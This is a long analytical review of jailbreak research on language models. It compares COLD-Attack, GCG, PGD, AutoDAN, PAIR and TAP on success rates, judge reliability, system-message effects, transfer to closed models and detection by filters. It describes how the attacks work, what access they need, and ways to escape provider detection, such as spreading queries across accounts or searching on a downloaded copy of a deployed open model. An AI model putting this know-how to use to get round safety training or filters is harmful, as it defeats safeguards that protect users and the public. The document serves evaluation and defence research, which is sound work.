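Guo and colleagues chose 50 AdvBench requests that cover many topics with few near-duplicates. They attacked four chat models with 7 billion parameters each: Vicuna 1.5, Guanaco, Mistral Instruct 0.2 and Llama 2 Chat. The models had no system message during the search or when answering.

For each request, COLD-Attack ran for 2,000 steps and produced eight suffixes of 20 tokens. The target model replied to all eight prompts, and GPT-4 picked the reply that best fulfilled the request without words of refusal. Only that reply counted towards the results.

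Guo and colleagues scored COLD-Attack by phrase matching and with GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 gives 1 if the reply promotes harm or illegal acts or gives dangerous instructions, and 0 otherwise. They used Vicuna to compute the prompts' perplexity.

Each pair of success rates in the table lists the rate measured by phrase matching first and the rate measured by the judge second. AutoDAN here refers to the attack that generates a fluent suffix one token at a time.

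| Model | GCG success | GCG perplexity | AutoDAN success | AutoDAN perplexity | COLD-Attack success | COLD-Attack perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100% / 92% | 822 | 90% / 84% | 33.4 | 100% / 86% | 33.0 |
| Guanaco | 100% / 84% | 407 | 100% / 80% | 50.5 | 96% / 84% | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 100% / 42% | 814 | 92% / 84% | 79.5 | 92% / 90% | 26.2 |
| Llama 2 | 90% / 68% | 5,740 | 92% / 68% | 152 | 92% / 66% | 24.8 |

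Each request counts for two percentage points, so COLD-Attack and GCG differ by only one request on Llama 2 by either measure. COLD-Attack's text is much more fluent, with a perplexity of 24.8 compared with 5,740 for GCG.

The judge gave COLD-Attack a success rate of 90% on Mistral and GCG 42%, but this large gap probably comes from the set-up. GCG stopped as soon as a reply contained no refusal phrase, even if the reply was not yet harmful. It also produced one prompt per request, while COLD-Attack and AutoDAN each produced eight, from which one could be chosen. In *CCJA*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested the same version of Mistral with a different judge, and GCG scored 83% and COLD-Attack 81%.

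Perplexity was even lower for the attacks on the other three models, so the fluency result does not depend on Vicuna being both a target and the model that measured perplexity. Guo and colleagues also tested the suffixes with BERT, which was trained partly to predict whether one sentence follows another. It classified between 88% and 98% of the suffixes as continuations of the request. However, several published examples break off mid-sentence, probably because the suffix length was fixed at 20 tokens.

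COLD-Attack's prompts also varied more than AutoDAN's. Between 79% and 96% of the short word sequences in COLD-Attack's prompts were distinct, depending on the model, compared with 43% to 58% for AutoDAN. A varied set of prompts is more useful for testing a model because it can reveal more than one weakness.

COLD-Attack remained effective on the full set of 520 AdvBench requests. The judged success rate was 67% on Llama 2, 90% on Mistral, 91% on Guanaco and 93% on Vicuna, with perplexities between 27 and 37. The larger, 13-billion-parameter versions were harder to attack, with judged success rates of 52% on Llama 2, 60% on Vicuna and 62% on Guanaco.

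### Paraphrases and bridges

When COLD-Attack reworded the whole request, the judge counted 74% of attacks as successful on Llama 2, 78% on Guanaco, 80% on Vicuna and 90% on Mistral. As a control, Guo and colleagues tested ordinary paraphrases written by GPT-4. These succeeded between 4% and 24% of the time, so rewording alone does not explain COLD-Attack's success rates.

A paraphrase should still ask for the same thing. On BERTScore, which compares two texts using contextual embeddings, COLD-Attack's paraphrases scored between 0.71 and 0.74 for similarity to the originals, and GPT-4's scored 0.75. An average like this can hide individual requests whose meaning has changed. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-scored other published attacks and found that some change a request's meaning when they restate it, so the model complies with the new wording without answering the original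 question.

Guo and colleagues also required some paraphrases to have a positive or negative mood. Between 70% and 100% of the prompts met this requirement, depending on the model and the mood. The judged success rate was lower than with plain paraphrasing in six of the eight combinations of model and mood. Negative paraphrases worked better than positive ones on Mistral (90% versus 60%) and Guanaco (80% versus 56%), and they worked equally well on Vicuna. On Llama 2, positive paraphrases worked better (58% versus 40%). That gap is only nine requests and could be chance, although positive paraphrases also did better in a separate test on Llama 2.

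In the bridge setting, COLD-Attack writes text between the request and a second instruction about the answer. The second instruction asks for a certain mood, certain keywords, a format such as JSON, or the style of a social media post. The table shows judged success on Llama 2, followed by the share of replies that followed the second instruction.

| Second instruction | No bridge | GCG | AutoDAN | COLD-Attack |
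|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | 22% / 24% | 52% / 32% | 72% / 50% | 88% / 64% |
| Keywords | 24% / 20% | 50% / 24% | 68% / 52% | 86% / 68% |
| Format | 8% / 10% | 44% / 28% | 74% / 46% | 86% / 72% |
| Style | 6% / 10% | 42% / 44% | 66% / 44% | 80% / 68% |

COLD-Attack scored best on both measures in every row. It also had the lowest perplexity, between 58 and 68, compared with 113 to 177 for AutoDAN and 1,800 to 2,700 for GCG. This is the clearest case for optimising all positions together, because the text has to fit what comes both before and after it.

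However, the second instruction contributes to the success. The bare requests succeeded 4% of the time on Llama 2, and adding an instruction about mood or keywords raised this to 22% or 24% without any search. The paper does not report how many replies were harmful and also followed the instruction. For mood, if the percentages for harmful replies and for replies that followed the instruction both refer to all 50 requests, between 52% and 64% of replies did both.

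### Running time

On one V100, an older Nvidia data-centre processor, COLD-Attack took about 15 minutes per request on Llama 2, and GCG took 235 minutes. Averaged over the four models, COLD-Attack took about 20 minutes to produce eight candidate prompts, and GCG took about 3.2 hours, roughly ten times as long. GCG's figure is for a full run of 500 steps, but it usually stopped earlier on the three easier models, so the difference in practice was probably smaller.

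COLD-Attack's speed advantage also depends on how many steps each attack runs. In the comparison by Xiu and colleagues on Llama 3, COLD-Attack took 1.7 hours and GCG took 16.1, with both limited to 300 steps. At the same speeds, the 2,000 steps that Guo and colleagues used for COLD-Attack would take about 11 hours and the 500 they used for GCG about 27, which would make COLD-Attack 2.4 times as fast. This is only a rough check on the tenfold figure, because it assumes that neither attack stopped early and the two studies used different hardware.

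### The cost of fluency

Guo and colleagues tested the trade-off between fluency and attack success on Llama 2 using four weights for the fluency energy, the largest a thousand times the smallest. The attack success rate (ASR) fell noticeably as the weight rose. They attribute this to the search doing less to lower the attack loss when the fluency weight is high.

The COLD-Attack paper describes its method as robust to changes in the weight of the attack energy, but the evidence for this is thin. It tests weights only from 20% below the usual value to 10% above it, and only on Mistral, where the attack nearly always works. The judged success rate stayed between 86% and 94%.

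GCG's success rate drops far more when its prompts are made fluent. When Guo and colleagues added a perplexity penalty to GCG, perplexity on Llama 2 fell from 5,740 to 1,142, and judged success fell from 68% to 28%. COLD-Attack reached 66% at a perplexity of 24.8. Its eight attempts may explain some of that lead, but AutoDAN also had eight, and its prompts had a perplexity of 152 at about the same success rate. COLD-Attack's way of combining fluency with attack success therefore seems to be an improvement, at least without a system message.

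### Adding a system message

After a conference accepted the paper, people who had tried the code on GitHub pointed out that system messages might affect the results. Guo and colleagues then repeated the suffix attack with each model's default system message. They left out Guanaco because they found no default message for it.

| Model | Phrase matching, without | Phrase matching, with | Judge, without | Judge, with |
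|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100% | 82% | 86% | 88% |
| Mistral | 92% | 98% | 90% | 64% |
| Llama 2 | 92% | 70% | 66% | 38% |

By the judge's count, COLD-Attack succeeded on 14 fewer of the 50 requests on Llama 2 and 13 fewer on Mistral when the system message was included. Each drop is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Vicuna's result hardly changed, probably because its default message calls for helpful, detailed and polite answers without mentioning safety, whereas the messages for Llama 2 and Mistral include instructions to be safe or to avoid harmful content.

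AutoDAN's judged success fell even more, from 68% to 18% on Llama 2 and from 84% to 20% on Mistral. The comparison does not include a success rate for GCG, so it does not show whether COLD-Attack still matches GCG under these conditions.

Many COLD-Attack prompts work without a system message even though the attack loss is still high when the search ends, but far fewer work with one. Guo and colleagues attribute this drop to the high remaining loss. Their loss curves are consistent with this explanation, but they come from sample runs and don't test it directly. Researchers could test it by lowering the attack loss further with the system message in place and checking whether the success rate recovers.

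These results are a better guide to the attack's practical strength than the main table, because chat applications commonly include a system message. The main table is the relevant one when an attacker runs an open model privately and can leave the message out.

### Eight attempts and one selector

GPT-4's choice among eight replies raises the reported success rate. If each suffix succeeded independently with probability q, the chance of at least one success in eight would be

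1 − (1 − q)⁸

If eight attempts on a request were independent, each would need only about a 12.6% chance of success for at least one to succeed 66% of the time. The true average for a single suffix on Llama 2 is probably higher, because attempts on the same request are not independent: some requests are easy and succeed many times, while others never do. The paper does not report this average. An attacker can also make eight attempts, so the 66% figure is meaningful, but it measures the success rate of eight attempts combined with a good selector.

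A further problem is that GPT-4 both selects the reply and judges it. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5.8% of failed replies. Among eight failed replies, the chance that it would accept at least one is

1 − 0.942⁸ ≈ 0.38

This assumes the errors are independent. If the selector always picked the reply that would fool the judge, the false-positive rate would rise from 5.8% to 38%. The real effect was probably smaller, because GPT-4 answered a different question when selecting than when judging. Still, the same model would probably make similar mistakes in both roles. Using a different judge for the final score would have reduced the problem.

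The two measures also give different success counts. On Llama 2, 46 replies passed phrase matching and 33 passed the judge, so the judge rejected at least 13 replies that contained no refusal phrase. But in the bridge test on Llama 2 with a mood instruction, 80% of replies passed phrase matching and 88% passed the judge, so GPT-4 must have judged some replies harmful even though they contained a listed phrase. The list includes short strings such as "As an", which can also appear in a compliant answer.

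### How reliable the judges are

Studies from 2026 confirm that a reply without a refusal is weak evidence that an attack succeeded. For *JailMeter*, Huang and colleagues collected GPT-4o mini's replies to a range of jailbreak attacks, removed those containing refusal phrases and had the rest labelled. Of the 330 labelled replies, 73 (22%) gave a complete and relevant answer to the original question. Phrase matching would have counted nearly all 330 as successes. The share for COLD-Attack could be quite different, because it depends on the attack, the model and how complete an answer has to be.

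Automatic judges do better, but they vary widely. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several with human majority votes on 596 replies from HarmBench. Precision is the share of the successes a judge counts that are real, and recall is the share of real successes that it counts. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but recalls between 0.06 and 0.65.

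These errors change an attack's measured success rate by a simple factor:

measured ASR = true ASR × recall / precision

If half of all replies were really harmful and these rates held, the measured ASR would be about 58% with the classifier, 3% or 4% with the chat model that has the lowest recall, and between 35% and 40% with the chat model that has the highest. Judging replies with a chat model can therefore make an attack look much weaker than it is, as well as stronger.

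Changing the model behind a judge can matter as much as changing its instructions. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to score their 330 replies with StrongREJECT, which first checks for refusal and then rates how specific and convincing an answer is. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 37.5%. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, applied StrongREJECT to the same replies using a Qwen model modified to refuse less, and the F1 score was 85%.

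Accuracy figures can also mislead on this dataset. The eight existing evaluation methods that Huang and colleagues compared were between 29% and 81% accurate, but a judge that rejected every reply would be right 78% of the time. Two of the eight missed every success. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the best of the six methods Mu compared. It wrongly accepted 5.8% of failed replies on one dataset and 3.9% on the other.

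A judge may also be more accurate for one attack than for another, which affects any comparison between them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports considerable differences of this kind, even with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each combination of model and attack. Attacks can distort a model's replies so that they no longer resemble those the judge was trained on. GCG's gibberish and COLD-Attack's fluent text may well produce different kinds of reply, so using the same judge for both could bias the comparison towards one attack.

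Guo and colleagues say that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human ones better than phrase matching did, but they give no figures, so the 66% success rate on Llama 2 cannot be corrected for the judge's errors. The bare requests succeeded 4% of the time, and the increase is still far too large to dismiss, especially since other groups have also found substantial success rates with other judges. Differences of a few points between attacks are not meaningful.

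### Later tests by other groups

Two groups have since used COLD-Attack as a baseline for their own attacks. Zhou and colleagues added each model's chat format to the search and judged the replies with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. Xiu and colleagues used their own five-part score and allowed 300 steps.

| Model | COLD-Attack, Zhou | GCG, Zhou | COLD-Attack, Xiu | GCG, Xiu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
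| Llama 2 7B | 44% | 65% | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 51% | 35% | 42% |
| Vicuna 7B | 86% | 81% | 51% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 78% | 76% | 89% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | – | – | 13% | 19% |

COLD-Attack works outside the original experiment, but neither it nor GCG is consistently better. The two attacks tied on Llama 2 in the original paper, but GCG later led by 21 points. COLD-Attack's 44% in that later test is closer to the 38% that Guo and colleagues found with a system message than to the 66% they found without one. The chat format, the judge and the choice among eight replies could each have lowered the figure. On Llama 3, the two groups' figures for COLD-Attack differ by 30 points, probably because Xiu and colleagues used a shorter search and a different score.

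The fluency advantage was much smaller in Zhou and colleagues' test, which measured perplexity with GPT-2. On Llama 2, COLD-Attack's prompts had a perplexity of 202 and GCG's had about twice that, 423, whereas Guo and colleagues had found a more than 200-fold difference. On Llama 3, the figures were 108 and 125. Values from GPT-2 and Vicuna are not directly comparable, but changing the measuring model seems unlikely to shrink the ratio so much on its own. The perplexity results also need some caution because the table gives exactly the same value for two different 13B models for four of the five attacks, which suggests a copying error.

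Both groups had an interest in showing that their own attack was better, and Xiu and colleagues ran COLD-Attack for less than a sixth of its usual steps. The results are therefore more useful as a sign of how much the score depends on the set-up than as a final ranking.

All the models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier. No independent test of the unmodified attack on a model from 2025 or 2026 was found, though one may exist, since other papers, such as *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025), also include COLD-Attack among their baselines. The closest evidence comes from Xiu and colleagues' attack, which by default uses an optimiser adapted from COLD-Attack and succeeded on recent open-weight models such as Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. Its results suggest that searching over logits can still work on newer models, but they don't show how often COLD-Attack itself would succeed, because Xiu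 and colleagues' attack also changes its target as it runs.

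## Model access and the comparison with black-box rewriting

PGD and COLD-Attack compute gradients through the model under attack, so an attacker cannot run them directly on a model offered only through a chat window or a paid interface. Black-box rewriting works there because it needs only the model's replies, but each attempt yields much less information, and every failed attempt reaches the provider. An attacker can also run the gradient search on an open model and send the finished prompt to a closed one. In the COLD-Attack experiments, this succeeded in up to 36% of cases.

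### What each method needs

To run PGD or COLD-Attack, an attacker needs the model's weights and enough processor memory to hold them. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 gigabytes for one with 70 billion. Computing the gradient requires additional memory. Geisler and colleagues attacked their 7-billion-parameter models on a processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. An attacker who has downloaded the weights of one of the largest open models would still need many such processors.

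In return, the attacker learns a great deal from each step, because a single gradient computation estimates the effect of every possible single-token change.

Other searches need less access. Some providers return the probabilities of the few most likely next tokens with each reply. A search can change some tokens at random and keep the change if it makes an opening such as "Sure" more probable. If the probability of "Sure" rises from 0.001 to 0.004, the model will almost certainly refuse both times, so the progress would not be visible from the replies alone. This search gets one useful number per query, and it fails if the provider withholds the probabilities or if "Sure" is not among the tokens listed.

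COLD-Attack needs a gradient through the target model at every Langevin step, so access to output probabilities alone is not enough to run it. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, a survey by Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), mistakenly lists it among the methods that use output probabilities instead of full gradients, probably because COLD-Attack adjusts logits. Those logits describe the attacker's prompt, not the model's output.

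### How PAIR and TAP reword a request

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR, uses one language model to write jailbreaks for another. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. Each round has four steps:

1. An attacker model proposes a wording of the request.
2. The target model replies.
3. A judge decides whether the reply does what the request asks.
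4. If it does not, the attacker model reads the wording, the reply and the score, and proposes a new wording.

To get a recipe from the model that refuses to give recipes for plum cake, the attacker model might first present the request as a question from a baking student. If the target refuses, the attacker model uses the refusal to write a prompt that takes a different approach. The attacker model's context includes the whole history, but the target receives each prompt in a new conversation.

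PAIR usually runs 30 of these exchanges in parallel, with at most three rounds each, so it sends no more than 90 queries per request. Chao and colleagues found that jailbreaks were most likely in the first or second round. When they allowed more than 50 rounds, the attacker model kept repeating itself. PAIR therefore relies more on trying many initial prompts than on refining one of them.

The attacker model does not have to be especially capable. Against Vicuna 13B, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests with Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with Vicuna itself and 69% with GPT-3.5, the largest of the three. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training made it a worse attacker, and that it was harder to get it to follow the required format.

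*Tree of Attacks* (2023) adds branching and pruning to this loop. In its method, TAP, the attacker model writes several revisions of each prompt kept from the previous round. An evaluator model discards off-topic revisions before the rest go to the target. After the target replies, only the highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. Suppose two prompts are kept and the attacker model writes three revisions of each. If the evaluator rejects two of the six as off topic, the target receives four, and the two with the highest scores go on. PAIR is the special case with one revision per prompt and no pruning. In the paper's tests, branching raised the success rate and pruning reduced the number of queries.

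Later black-box methods differ from earlier ones mostly in how they reword the request. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, a survey by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), describes one that first rewords a request and then embeds it in another task, such as completing code. Wu and colleagues describe another that draws on 40 persuasion techniques. They also cite a success rate of up to 94% for TAP on the 2024 model GPT-4o, with 30 queries.

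The kind of rewording that works best varies with the target model. When Wu and colleagues ran seven attacks on DeepSeek and GPT models, DeepSeek partly resisted prompts that TAP had found on another model but was more vulnerable to jailbreaks written by people. GPT-4 Turbo was more consistent across the attacks.

### Queries, cost and exposure

The "twenty queries" in the title of the PAIR paper refers to successful searches. An attacker also has to make the 90 queries that PAIR uses each time it fails, so the last column of this table includes them. That column is calculated from the other two and the 100 requests that Chao and colleagues tested on each model.

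| Target | PAIR success | Average queries in a successful search | Total queries per jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4% | 56.0 | 2,216 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 2,924 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | – |

PAIR needs few queries against models that are easy to jailbreak, but far more against those with stronger safety training. The average number of queries per successful search can be misleading because it excludes failures. For Claude Instant 1.2, the average is only 13.7, but 97 searches failed.

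The judge's errors make the success rates uncertain. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three people on 100 replies and chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier, because it wrongly accepted only 7% of failed replies. It also missed 47% of real successes, which would make PAIR look weaker than it is. But PAIR stops as soon as the judge accepts a reply, so wrongly accepting any one of up to 90 replies would count as a success. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 7%, almost every failed search would end in a false success, but Llama Guard accepted none of the roughly 9,000 replies from Claude 2.1. Plain refusals must be easy to recognise, and the errors probably occur on borderline replies from models that partly comply.

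On Vicuna, PAIR took an average of 34 seconds and cost less than three cents per request, using an ordinary processor. GCG took 1.8 hours and used 72 gigabytes of memory on a graphics processor. COLD-Attack took about 20 minutes per request on older hardware.

Chao and colleagues also compare PAIR's few dozen queries with about 256,000 for GCG. These counts fairly compare how often each method runs the target model, but not how visible the attacks are to a provider, because GCG's queries are forward passes on the attacker's own copy of the model.

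PAIR's queries to a closed model all go through the provider. The test on GPT-4 took about 5,800 queries for 100 requests, and all but 48 of those queries failed. The provider could search an account's history for differently worded attempts at the same prohibited request. Spreading the queries over many accounts would make this pattern harder to find. If the attacker searches on an open model instead, the provider can inspect only the finished prompts and the replies to them.

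| | PGD | COLD-Attack | Search on token probabilities | PAIR and TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights | Weights | Probabilities of likely tokens | Replies |
| Feedback per step | Gradient of one loss | Gradient of several energies | One probability | A reply and a score |
| Queries to the provider during the search | None | None | At every step | At every attempt |
| Graphics processor | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
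| Text of the prompt | Usually gibberish | Fluent | Usually gibberish | Fluent |

The prompts also differ in variety. PAIR's attacker model works from three sets of instructions, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. Role-play alone was enough for 82 of the 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna. COLD-Attack has no such starting instructions, and its prompts repeat few word sequences. Guo and colleagues regard white-box and black-box attacks as complementary, since black-box methods can test commercial models but tend to follow patterns.

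### The claim of 92% against 9.3%

The COLD-Attack paper also compares success rates. On Llama 2, it reports 92% for COLD-Attack and 9.3% each for PAIR and TAP. On Vicuna, it reports 100% for COLD-Attack, 53.5% for PAIR and 51% for TAP. Guo and colleagues measured only the COLD-Attack rates themselves and took the others from HarmBench, a benchmark on which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested 18 attacks and 33 models.

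The two sets of results come from very different tests. COLD-Attack's figures come from its main experiment, which used 50 AdvBench requests, phrase matching to judge success, and the best of eight replies. HarmBench has 400 text requests. A quarter of them ask for copyrighted text and count as successes only if the reply contains it. A classifier trained for the purpose judges the replies to the rest.

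The COLD-Attack paper compares results between papers. Mazeika and colleagues called such comparisons "effectively meaningless" because earlier papers had not agreed on a reply length. They found that length alone could change a phrase-matching success rate by up to 30%.

GCG can serve as a common reference, because all three groups tested it on Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Test on Llama 2 | COLD-Attack | GCG | PAIR | TAP |
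|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo, phrase matching, no system message | 92% | 90% | – | – |
| Guo, GPT-4 judge, no system message | 66% | 68% | – | – |
| Guo, GPT-4 judge, default system message | 38% | – | – | – |
| Mazeika, HarmBench classifier | – | 31.8% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Chao, Llama Guard, default system message | – | 2% | 4% | – |

GCG's success rate falls from 90% in the first test to 31.8% on HarmBench. If COLD-Attack's rate fell as much, it would be a little over three times PAIR's instead of ten times. Even that may be too high, since Zhou and colleagues later found that COLD-Attack succeeded 44% of the time on Llama 2, compared with 65% for GCG. Applying that ratio to GCG's HarmBench result gives COLD-Attack a rate of about 22%, slightly more than twice PAIR's. These are rough estimates, because an attack's relative strength can change with the requests and the judge.

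The results from Chao and colleagues give no evidence that gradients help. On Llama 2, PAIR and GCG differ by two requests out of 100, which could easily be chance. On Vicuna 13B, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests and GCG on 56%. COLD-Attack may well do better than PAIR on Llama 2, but its tenfold lead comes mostly from differences between the tests.

Guo and colleagues themselves tested one black-box method, DeepInception, which places a request inside several layers of fiction. It succeeded on 22% of requests on Llama 2 and between 42% and 54% on the other three models. COLD-Attack's lead over DeepInception is more credible because the test conditions were more similar, although DeepInception uses a fixed template, while PAIR and TAP revise their prompts based on the model's replies.

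### Transfer to closed models

Guo and colleagues tested transfer by sending prompts found on four open models to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives success rates as judged by GPT-4. As before, AutoDAN refers to the attack that writes a fluent suffix one token at a time.

| Prompts found on | COLD-Attack, GPT-3.5 | GCG, GPT-3.5 | AutoDAN, GPT-3.5 | COLD-Attack, GPT-4 | AutoDAN, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
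| Guanaco | 26% | 10% | 18% | 34% | 30% |
| Mistral | 32% | 10% | 26% | 30% | 24% |
| Llama 2 | 30% | 10% | 12% | 32% | 24% |
| Vicuna | 16% | 16% | 34% | 36% | 34% |

The requests alone succeeded 2% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 6% on GPT-4. COLD-Attack's rates are much higher, so its prompts do transfer. Differences of a few percentage points mean little, because a rate of 30% on 50 requests has a standard error of about 6.5 points. On GPT-4, COLD-Attack leads AutoDAN by at most four requests out of 50.

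The choice of open model had no consistent effect on transfer to GPT-3.5. Vicuna might be expected to share GPT-3.5's weaknesses because its developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. AutoDAN's prompts did transfer best from Vicuna, but COLD-Attack's transferred worst from it.

The other attack called AutoDAN, which starts from human-written jailbreaks, did better than COLD-Attack on GPT-3.5, with success rates of 40% to 60%. On GPT-4 its rates were 34% to 46%, close to COLD-Attack's. Gradient search therefore did not give the best transfer in these tests, although Guo and colleagues point out that COLD-Attack needs no human-written starting text.

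Prompts from black-box rewriting also transfer to other models. Chao and colleagues took the PAIR and GCG prompts that had worked on Vicuna and tested them on other models. The PAIR prompts worked 52% of the time on GPT-3.5, 27% on GPT-4 and 25% on Gemini Pro. The GCG prompts worked 57% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 4% on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Neither method exceeded 1% on Llama 2 or the two Claude models. An attack can therefore have a much higher average transfer rate than its success rate on some targets, where it almost never works.

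PGD's prompts might also transfer, although Geisler and colleagues did not test any closed models. GCG's results show that a gibberish suffix can sometimes work on a model that was not used to find it.

The closed models in these tests date from 2023 and early 2024, and their developers have since released several generations of successors. The figures show that attacks can transfer from open to closed models, but they are not estimates of how often transfer would succeed in 2026.

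### Why some prompts transfer

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed evidence on why suffixes transfer. They used GCG to find 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. This gave them 10,000 suffixes per model to try on other requests.

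Their explanation uses the refusal direction, which earlier researchers had identified inside safety-trained models. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a vector of numbers called activations. The refusal direction v at a given layer is

v = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

Moving a model's activations along v makes it refuse harmless requests, and moving them the other way makes it refuse harmful ones less often. For a request with activation a and the same request with a suffix, whose activation is b, Ball and colleagues define the suffix push as

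push = a · v − b · v

Here the dot is the inner product. They also measure how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to v, and call this the orthogonal shift.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, v is (1, 0), and the model refuses whenever the first number is above 2. If the bare request for plum cake has the activation (4, 1) and a suffix changes it to (1.5, 2), the push is 2.5 and the orthogonal shift is 1. The suffix works because it lowers the first number below 2. The same push would fail on a request whose first number is 5, and a push of 1 would fail on both requests.

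The main results fit this explanation. Requests that pointed less strongly in the refusal direction were easier to jailbreak, and the suffixes that transferred were mainly those that pushed strongly away from that direction. The orthogonal shift mattered less, and its effect varied between models. Ball and colleagues also used these findings to modify existing attacks and raised their success rates, which is better evidence of a causal link than correlations alone.

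Similarity of meaning between two requests poorly predicted whether a suffix would transfer from one to the other. Across 990,000 combinations per model, similarity accounted for at most 4.8% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the request GCG had optimised them for but worked on others. An attacker may therefore gain more from collecting strong suffixes than from matching each suffix to a similar request.

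Suffixes from Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen 2.5 3B than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. Ball and colleagues describe this as transfer from a better-aligned model to a less aligned one. Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to jailbreak with its own suffixes, so much of the difference may be due to Qwen's weak defenses. A closed model could be much harder to jailbreak, and outsiders cannot measure its refusal direction.

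Chao and colleagues explain PAIR's transfer differently, attributing it to meaningful prompts, which may exploit weaknesses that models share because of similar training data. COLD-Attack's fluent prompts might benefit in the same way, and they transferred to GPT-3.5 better than GCG's from three of the four open models. But the two attacks also differ in their search methods and in how many prompts they generate, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of fluency. The two explanations are compatible, since a persuasive story could also move activations away from the refusal direction.

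The search objective also affects how well suffixes transfer. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) changes the loss to emphasize tokens that set the format of an affirmative answer over those that repeat the request. Suffixes found on Llama 2 and Mistral with this loss transferred better to Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The paper suggests that format tokens are useful for many requests. This is another reason to doubt the fixed target response in PGD and COLD-Attack, which includes the subject of the request.

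Transfer also depends on the form of the attack. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks on a model's input data, which can transfer, from attacks on its internal representations, which do not. Models process the same text in broadly similar ways, but each has its own embeddings, so a vector that works in one may be meaningless in another. PGD and COLD-Attack search over mixtures of tokens but produce text in the end, so they have a chance of transferring, unlike pure embedding attacks.

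The same paper argues that open models such as GPT-OSS, Llama and Gemma are a serious risk to closed ones because an attacker can use them to develop universal jailbreaks, meaning prompts that work for any request. It says no black-box method can produce these for large frontier models. PAIR and TAP would not produce them because they search for a new prompt for each request.

### The threat from open weights

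Someone who wants to misuse an open model on their own computer has little reason to search for jailbreaks, because they can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Wu and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful training examples substantially weakened a model's safety training. Fine-tuning takes some computation once, and the change applies to every later request. PGD and COLD-Attack would have to search again for each request or find a prompt that works for many.

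Prompt search becomes more useful when somebody else runs the model. Many companies build services on open models without changing the weights. A user of such a service can't fine-tune the company's copy but can download an identical one, search on it and submit the resulting prompt. The attacker then has white-box access, and the prompt doesn't have to transfer to a different model. The attack could still fail because of a system message or filter that the attacker doesn't know about, and COLD-Attack's results on Llama 2 and Mistral show that even a default system message can make a large difference.

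Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If that is right, the open models that PGD and COLD-Attack can attack directly are not far behind the most capable models. A jailbreak of a closed model would also offer something that open models cannot for only about four months, after which someone with enough hardware could fine-tune a comparable open model instead. The estimate is for general capability, though, and the gap in a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

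An attacker targeting a closed model has to choose between transferring prompts from another model, which may not work, and querying the target repeatedly, which the provider can see. PAIR's direct success rate on GPT-4 was 48%, and COLD-Attack's transfer rate was between 30% and 36%. The tests used different requests and judges, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods, but they don't suggest that gradients gave outsiders a large advantage. PAIR was also much easier to run.

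Developers are better placed to use gradient attacks because they have white-box access to their own closed models. Fine-tuning a model until it complies shows only that its refusals can be removed, which is already known. Searching for prompts tests whether the unchanged model can withstand what a user might type, and a gradient search may find weaknesses that rewording would miss. Geisler and colleagues cite this kind of testing as their reason for publishing a faster attack, arguing that large studies and adversarial training need one and that these benefits outweigh the risk.

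## What filters and guard models detect

A provider that offers a model through a chat window can check each prompt before it reaches the model and each reply before it reaches the user. Attacks that leave gibberish in the prompt, as PGD and GCG usually do, are the easiest to catch. COLD-Attack's fluent prompts mostly pass a filter for improbable text, but a filter applied to the model's replies stopped more than half of the attacks that had counted as successful.

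### Three meanings of stealth

An attack can be stealthy because its text looks natural, because the part the attacker changed is hard to locate, or because the prompt hides the harmful intent. These properties are separate, and each affects different defences.

For the model that refuses to give recipes for plum cake, a PGD prompt without a fluency term consists of the request in plain words and a string of unrelated tokens. A reader would notice the odd text, see where it starts and understand the request. A COLD-Attack suffix might instead say that the recipe is for a birthday. This looks natural, but the prompt still begins with the exact request. A COLD-Attack paraphrase has no separate attack text, but it still asks for a recipe. Black-box rewriting, as in PAIR and TAP, can go further and turn the request into a story in which a baker dictates notes to an apprentice.

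| Attack | Text looks natural | Changed part hard to locate | Intent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD without a fluency term | No | No | No |
| COLD-Attack, suffix | Yes | Partly | No |
| COLD-Attack, bridge | Yes | Yes | No |
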